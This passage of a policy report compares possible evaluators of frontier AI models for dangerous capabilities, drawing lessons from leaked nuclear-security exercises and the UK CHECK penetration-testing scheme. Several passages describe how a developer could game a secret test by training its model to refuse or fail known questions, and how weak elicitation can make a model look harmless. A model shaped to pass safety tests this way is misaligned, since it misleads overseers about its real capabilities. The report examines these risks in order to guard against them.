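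The case for a new centre depends on showing that existing ones cannot do the job. According to the proposal, the Software Engineering Institute's AI work concentrates on defence and does not cover the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. In its October proposal, however, the Federation recommends the same institute as an assessor of frontier models. The two positions are partly compatible because the October plan covers only hacking, where defence experience is useful. Still, a centre with excellent security engineers may have little practice at getting the best performance out of a new model.

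Pay is a large part of the case for the laboratory. According to the proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the maximum that most federal employees can earn, and senior researchers receive at least five times as much. An FFRDC can pay more than an agency, but probably not enough to match those salaries. The proposal therefore relies on researchers who would accept lower pay in exchange for public service, interesting problems and the freedom to publish.

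Classified tests would remove much of that last attraction. If the laboratory assigned its best researchers to score them, those researchers would face the publication limits they had hoped to escape by leaving industry. The laboratory would probably recruit better if it did mostly open research and kept a small cleared group.

The proposal's prototype would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full version would be closer in size to the Software Engineering Institute, which the proposal describes as having about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million. CAISI would supply the expertise to judge the laboratory's work, so at its present funding it would be overseeing an organisation with 13 times its budget.

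Setting up an FFRDC typically takes 12 to 18 months from the first public notice. If Commerce had given notice on December 1, 2026, the laboratory would have opened between December 2027 and June 2028. OpenAI's models took much less time than that to go from never breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network to succeeding every time. A new laboratory could help test later generations of models, but existing organisations will have to test the ones due in 2027.

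Commerce is a more practical sponsor than the Defense Department, which Congress has barred every year since 1993 from creating new FFRDCs. A Commerce laboratory would also be independent of the NSA. But it would still depend on an administration that has told Commerce's testing centre to stop publishing reports, so its founding agreement would need to protect its freedom to publish.

### National laboratories already do government work as contractors

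Contractors run most of the national laboratories, although people usually describe tests there as government testing. All 16 of the Energy Department's federally funded research and development centres are contractor-run laboratories, including the three that work on nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* describes such centres as government-owned and contractor-operated. A physicist at Los Alamos can therefore hold a clearance and work on nuclear secrets for an entire career without being a federal employee.

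The nuclear agency NNSA built its classifier for Claude with the national laboratories, so cleared contractors have already contributed to the most secret field of AI safety work. Keeping nuclear-related AI tests within "the government" can therefore still involve contractors as well as civil servants.

The laboratories have far more people and equipment than CAISI. The three weapons laboratories spent about $10.9 billion on R&D in 2025, more than 1,000 times CAISI's annual budget. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading AI developers, told the administration that the national laboratories and NIST were well placed to help improve evaluation science. Those developers have an interest in who tests them, but the laboratories have the weapons expertise that AI companies lack.

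Their security record is less impressive. Gallo recalls that two Los Alamos hard drives went missing in 2000. In 2004, mishandled classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student led to a seven-month shutdown of the laboratory that cost $370 million. These incidents are old, and large organisations that hold many secrets will have some failures, but they show that a contractor approved to hold secrets may still fail to protect them.

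The laboratories also work closely with the companies whose models they might test. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer to speed up national security research. Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to bring laboratories and companies together to build AI models for science.

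AI developers and the laboratories both gain from these partnerships. Developers are running short of good training data, and the laboratories hold decades of scientific data, much of it not yet in a form that models can learn from. The laboratories' supercomputers can also produce new data by simulating physical processes. In return, the laboratories get models that can help design experiments and find weaknesses in the nuclear stockpile.

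CSIS is mainly concerned with hackers. It says the classified weapons systems sit on closed networks, but warns that the computer systems around them are often less protected, so a hacker trying to steal a company's model might also find information related to nuclear weapons. An unreleased model sent for testing would be another valuable target, which is a good reason to run it on a closed network even when the test questions are unclassified.

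The partnerships also give individual laboratories the same kind of conflict of interest that the Energy Department has. If Los Alamos reported that an OpenAI model could give serious help with a weapon, the finding might lead to restrictions on a tool its own scientists used. Nobody has shown that a laboratory softened a result for this reason.

Direct payments are probably a smaller concern. Businesses of all kinds paid for $45.6 million of R&D at Los Alamos in 2025, about 1.1% of its total, and the figures do not show how much came from AI companies. The laboratory could lose all of this money and remain open. Losing access to the best models could do more harm to its research.

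The Energy Department could reduce the conflict by choosing a laboratory that does not work closely with the developer. For example, Livermore could test OpenAI's models while Los Alamos tested Anthropic's, as long as neither had a similar partnership with the company it was testing. This would not help if the department itself wanted a good result for a company in one of its programmes.

### Scale AI's offer to build tests for the government

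Scale AI, which built the chemistry test DualChem with CAISI, wants the government to buy many more tests from private companies. In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (May 2026), the company argues that the government relies too heavily on developers to assess and disclose the risks of their own models.

Scale proposes dividing the work among three groups. Government agencies would choose the risks to study and supply experts on them. Outside evaluators would write the tests, run them and report the results. Developers would provide early access to their models. The government would then interpret the findings and warn those who needed to prepare.

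This division could work without giving Scale any classified information, because cleared officials could interpret the detailed results themselves. It would work less well if the questions were classified, since Scale would need cleared staff and a facility clearance to write or run the test. Scale's post does not discuss clearances.

Scale writes that the government could start immediately, without new laws or agencies. That is plausible for unclassified tests, because DualChem already exists and CAISI has access agreements with several developers. Scale also writes that the government should be able to evaluate foreign models "within days" of release. This seems achievable with an existing test, but DualChem arrived 20 months after Scale signed its agreement with the government.

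Scale has a clear conflict of interest, because it earns money from AI developers and may not want to embarrass them. It says it has worked since 2023 with "the world's leading AI model builders", and OpenAI used it to recruit the nuclear experts who questioned o3-mini. The blog post in which Scale offers impartial tests ends with an advertisement for customers who need help with a "data bottleneck".

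Problems could arise even if everyone at Scale were honest. Suppose a chemist writes test questions about purification for the government and is later hired to write training material on chemistry for a developer. The chemist might never reuse a question but could easily cover the same ideas. The developer's next model would then score higher on the government's test because it was better prepared, and officials might wrongly conclude that it had improved more generally.

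A government contract could address this by requiring separate teams and barring Scale from selling training data on the tested subject for a set period. It could also require Scale to disclose which developers buy from it and whether any of them owns part of it. FFRDCs already accept stricter terms of this kind as a condition of their status.

However, Scale depends less on any one agency. If CAISI disliked a result, Scale would still have other customers, while the four defence centres would have almost no one else to work for. Scale can also publish, as it did with DualChem.

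FFRDCs are supposed to do only work that other contractors cannot do as effectively, which is also a legal argument for using companies. Gallo cites a 2016 report in which the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory body, said that for-profit firms could by then provide most of the technical services once available only from FFRDCs. The board still saw good reasons to use the centres in many cases, such as avoiding conflicts of interest. If several companies gained clearances and experience with AI tests, avoiding such conflicts would be the main reason left to prefer an FFRDC for this work.

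The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on a framework that would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. It doubts that a new private industry is worth building to serve only about five frontier developers, and suggests that government-run tests could be faster and more independent. This argument is persuasive for classified work, where one well-staffed team could cover every developer and fewer people would need to know the secrets. It is weaker for unclassified tests, since companies like Scale already exist and comparing the results of several competing tests can reveal mistakes.

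### Developers' own staff inside the NSA

AI developers may be getting cleared access before the organisations that check them. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping the agency use Anthropic's Mythos model and adapt it for specialised tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The newspaper's unnamed sources, who were familiar with the arrangement, did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations.

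Only Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says that the engineers have clearances and support the evaluation of commercial models, and it gives no source for either claim. The engineers probably do have clearances, given their work. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, told CPO Magazine that cleared contractors have always worked beside government staff on offensive hacking programmes. The claim about evaluation is more doubtful, because helping an agency use a model is a different job from judging how dangerous the model is.

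The arrangement is surprising because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, which in theory barred the company from working for any part of the Defense Department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos anyway by April, when only about 40 organisations had access. But on June 23, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer Mythos 5.

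Developers' engineers could improve a classified test because they know how to set up their model, which tools it works well with and why it might fail at a task it could normally do. An evaluator without that knowledge may see the model score low and wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

An AI developer's cleared staff should not help write the answer key or mark the results. In the cake example, suppose an engineer from the chatbot's maker learns that the rival bakers' only problem is the oven door. She keeps the secret, but when her colleagues discuss which baking questions the chatbot should refuse, she argues for questions about ovens. The next version refuses them and passes the government's test. This is useful if the government was right about the oven door. If it was wrong, or if the bakers later get stuck on something else, the test will make the chatbot look safer than it is.

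Testing a competitor's model would create a different problem. An Anthropic engineer who helped the NSA test an OpenAI model would see a rival's unreleased product and might have a say in whether its release was delayed. The NSA could avoid this by letting developers' staff work only on their own company's models, and by limiting that work to setting up the models and explaining how to use them.

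Developers may soon have more cleared employees. According to Small Wars Journal, the company partnerships in NSPM-11 will extend the arrangement at the NSA across the national security agencies. If so, developers' employees could learn more about classified tests than outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research, which would remain independent but lack that information.

### How the contractors compare

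None of these contractors does well on all five questions.

| Contractor | May it see the secrets? | Does it have the AI skill? | Is it independent of developers? | Is it independent of its government sponsor? | Can it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence research centres | Yes, when a task requires it | Strong on hacking; less proven on frontier models | Mostly, though parent organisations may have ties | No, especially if the NSA is the sponsor | Not under the October proposal |
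| National laboratories | Yes, including nuclear weapons secrets | Strong on weapons science and on using AI for research | Partly; some rely on developers' models | No | Yes for unclassified work, such as the Los Alamos biology pilot |
| Proposed national AI laboratory | Only staff who get clearances | Yes, if it can recruit | Yes, if its agreement rules out developers' money | Independent of the NSA but not of Commerce | Yes for unclassified work |
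| Scale AI | Not needed for the work it proposes | Strong on writing and running tests | No; developers are customers | More than the others, because it has other income | Yes for unclassified tests |
| Developers' staff at the NSA | Probably | Very strong on their own models | No | Partly; the developer employs them, but the NSA controls their access | Very unlikely |

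## Two older schemes that used cleared private testers

Governments used private companies to run sensitive security tests long before they began testing AI models. In the United States, contractors have helped plan and carry out mock attacks on nuclear sites. In Britain, vetted companies try to break into government computer systems under a scheme called CHECK.

### The 2003 exercise at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium for NNSA. In 2003 its guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut Services. Guards at such a site normally need security clearances. Y-12 tested its guards with mock attacks in which everyone wore laser gear that registered who had been "shot". Each live exercise cost $50,000 to $85,000, so planners simulated most attacks on a computer and staged only a few to check the simulations.

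On June 26, 2003, the guards faced four mock attacks. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious because simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two of the Wackenhut personnel due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or that they had told others. But the inspectors watched the same simulations and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

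The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been leaking attack plans, including which wall the attackers would hit, since the mid-1980s, under several contractors. Some described guards who had covered their laser sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline so that simulated shots wouldn't register. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them.

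Two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. They said the company trained its guards to defend the site's weakest points, which the tests also concentrated on, so a guard might easily mistake good training for a leak. This could explain some of the older stories, but not the June exercise. A high score by an AI model on a private test can also leave doubt about whether the model was trained well or the test leaked.

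One insider passed the plans to another, which a background check is not designed to prevent. Nobody accused the guards of giving secrets to an enemy. Wackenhut's fee depended partly on its performance, yet it helped plan tests that its own guards would take. The inspector general recommended that officials reconsider this double role, add barriers between planners and guards, and consider the findings when setting the fee, and NNSA agreed.

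The same thing happened nine years later, when the Energy Department sent a team to inspect the guard force after a security breach at Y-12 in July 2012. Guards got advance copies of the questions for a written test and shared them widely, according to the Associated Press article *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. The inspector general warned that similar leaks might have gone unnoticed at other sites.

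### Wackenhut as both guard and attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses mock attacks to test civilian nuclear power plants. Before 2001, the attackers were often guards, sometimes from the plant being tested. After the September 11 attacks, the NRC made the exercises harder and found that the guards playing attackers were not always skilled enough.

In December 2003 the commissioners decided that the industry should supply a trained team. To form its own team, the NRC would have had to hire 40 people with special operations or security training, which it could not have done by its October 2004 deadline. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, invited bids and received two. In June 2004 it chose Wackenhut, which already guarded about half the country's nuclear power plants.

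The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called this "a blatant conflict of interest". Critics feared that Wackenhut's attackers would go easy on Wackenhut's guards. An NRC official also wondered whether the attackers would be more aggressive at plants guarded by Wackenhut's competitors.

Government Executive's *Nuclear plants meet deadline for security improvements* (2004) reports that the NRC and NEI both defended the choice by citing Wackenhut's experience protecting nuclear plants. In CorpWatch's *Conflict of interest may hurt nuke security*, Wackenhut and an industry spokesman added that the government set up the tests and would grade them. One commissioner argued that the old system had been worse because a plant's own guards could play the attackers. He was right, but that does not show that the new system was good enough.

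The Energy Department had offered the NRC an alternative team in June 2003, but NRC staff left the offer out of the paper they gave the commissioners. The department would probably have hired Wackenhut Services, the subsidiary whose staff saw the attack plans at Y-12 that month. The subsidiary did not guard any power plants, so using it would have reduced the conflict of interest, but its likely selection also suggests that there were few suppliers.

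NEI and Wackenhut made three commitments:

- The head of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, and no longer to the head of its nuclear guard division.
- The team would include guards from plants that competitors protected. They eventually made up about a third of it.
- No one would attack the plant where they normally worked.

The NRC kept control of the test. Its inspectors chose the targets, approved the attack plans and judged the result, while its contractors followed the attackers during the exercise. The inspectors also knew how long guards should take to reach each position, so an unexpected response could reveal a leak.

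The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found these steps reasonable. Investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had leaked the plans. But they concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between Wackenhut's guards and its attackers. The commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them.

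The investigators also found that the NRC had sent exercise schedules long before the recipients needed them. A plant employee on loan to NEI may have passed on the date of an exercise. The Wackenhut manager in charge of the attackers received the schedule without signing the NRC's confidentiality agreement for it. He moved to another operations job in the company in March 2006, taking his knowledge of the attack programme with him.

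GAO, Congress's audit office, also observed three inspections and reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (March 2006) that a lapse in protecting one attack plan might have helped the guards do better. The two offices' findings are compatible because three exercises are a small sample. If leaks affected one exercise in ten, someone who watched three would have a 73% chance of seeing no leaks.

The NRC later required the attackers to be separate from the plant's guards, according to a version of its *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* archived in 2012. The fact sheet still named Wackenhut as the attackers' manager.

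### How CHECK approves and supervises testers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme in which approved companies carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) for government departments, other public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The government turned to private companies because demand for such tests was growing, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Find the answers, start the journey*.

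NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets requirements for companies and their staff. A company must hold a basic cybersecurity certificate and follow NCSC's testing method. Each tester needs a professional qualification and at least SC clearance, and some customers require a higher level. Team leaders need a more senior qualification and cannot work for another CHECK company.

Under its older *Service Provision Guidelines*, NCSC sponsored SC clearances for approved testers who did not have them. A similar rule would help AI evaluators, who also need sponsors. NCSC no longer sponsors every tester's clearance, and its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) tells customers to make sure that clearances are valid.

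The government's *IT Health Check (ITHC) supporting guidance* requires central government bodies to choose from CHECK's members. The customer chooses the company, pays for the test and agrees on its scope, so a customer who wanted a clean report could look for an undemanding tester or leave the weakest part of a system out of the test.

CHECK has some protection against this. A company that thinks a customer has asked for the wrong test must say so and, if the customer insists, record its advice in the report. The report must also list any restrictions the customer imposed. The company sends NCSC a copy unless the system is classified Secret or above. In that case, the customer keeps the report and must show it to NCSC on request.

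NCSC reviews random samples of testing companies' work. It has increased the number and frequency of these reviews, according to Pen Test Partners' *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*. NCSC shares the results only with the company reviewed, so customers cannot use them to compare testers. Some customers are also uncomfortable with their reports going to NCSC.

CHECK had at least eight member companies in 2016, and probably more. Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed people from eight of them for *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*. They found that clients of the British testing industry as a whole often received "ambiguous and inconsistent services", with most of the problems arising before and after the test itself. Most interviewees nevertheless thought that schemes like CHECK had raised standards.

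CHECK approval also does not cover every skill. NCSC has not assessed whether any member can analyse specialised industrial equipment, and it tells customers to verify members' claims to have this skill themselves. Cleared hacking specialists with no experience of AI models would need a similar check of their skills before evaluating one.

Some of the exams that testers take have leaked. CREST, an industry body, sets exams that testers can use when they apply to the UK Cyber Security Council for the professional titles that CHECK requires. In August 2020, someone found documents from the security company NCC Group online. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* reports that about 25 of some 400 files contained material related to CREST exams. An independent investigator traced the breaches to 2012–2014 and found no evidence that any candidate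 had gained an advantage or that NCC Group had approved of the leak. The people involved had signed nondisclosure agreements, but the breaches still happened and took at least six years to come to light.

### What vetting can and cannot prevent

Vetting checks whether someone is likely to keep secrets, but not whether their employer would profit from a particular test result. Wackenhut's mock attackers at the power plants had passed vetting, but the NRC still needed rules about who could attack which plant.

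| | Y-12 in 2003 | Power plants from 2004 | CHECK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the company? | Energy Department | The industry's trade association | The customer |
| Who planned the test? | Wackenhut took part | The NRC chose targets; Wackenhut's team drafted the attacks | The company, within a scope agreed with the customer |
| What needed protection? | The attack plans | Dates, targets and attack plans | The customer's system and its flaws |
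| Who might want a good result? | Wackenhut | Plant owners, and Wackenhut where it supplied the guards | Some customers |

CHECK mainly protects information about the system under test. The testers' methods can be public, and the older guidelines called for tools and techniques available to any attacker. CHECK is closer to the work of UK AISI's outside suppliers than to the NSA's classified benchmark, where the questions may be secret.

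The mock attacks are a better comparison for a classified benchmark, because advance knowledge of the plan can ruin the test. Guards want to do well, but an AI developer often has an incentive for its model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills. A developer that knew the secret questions could train the model to refuse or fail them.

At Y-12, the computer simulations gave the site manager a reason to doubt the result, and public tests could do the same for a classified AI benchmark. If a model did very well on public hacking challenges but unusually badly on secret ones, officials should check for a leak. The scores alone would not prove cheating, because the secret questions might just be harder.

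Vetted testers also need to be independent of the company whose product they test. The defence research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes using have few financial ties to AI developers, so they would avoid Wackenhut's particular conflict of interest. Where a developer chooses and pays the evaluator, a rule like CHECK's would help by requiring the evaluator to send the government its full report, including any limits the developer had placed on the test.

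That rule would be even more useful in AI. A government department that hires a CHECK company usually has good reason to want its own weaknesses found. But if an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who did not commission the test.

### AI tests have to change faster

The NRC tests each power plant at least once every three years. This can work because a plant's walls, guard posts and reactor change slowly. An AI evaluator who tested models in December 2023 and waited three years would have missed nearly every model people used in between.

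The test itself can also become too easy, as UK AISI found with Zero Energy. NCSC reviews its CHECK standard once a year, which would be too slow for a fixed set of AI hacking tasks.

A team that tests each plant every three years can also manage long waits for clearances more easily than AI evaluators can. If a secret AI test leaked, its owner would need already cleared people ready to write a replacement.

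CHECK avoids part of this problem because it approves testers and a general method rather than a fixed set of attacks. The older guidelines called for particular attention to the most recently publicised software flaws. A government could similarly approve and clear AI evaluators in advance, then let them write new questions for each model.

But new questions make scores harder to compare. A developer whose model crossed the NSA's threshold could reasonably complain if a competitor's model had faced an easier test. The evaluators could reduce this problem by giving every model a few shared questions alongside the new ones, and by running the new questions on an older model to measure their difficulty. They would have to replace the shared questions once most models could answer them.
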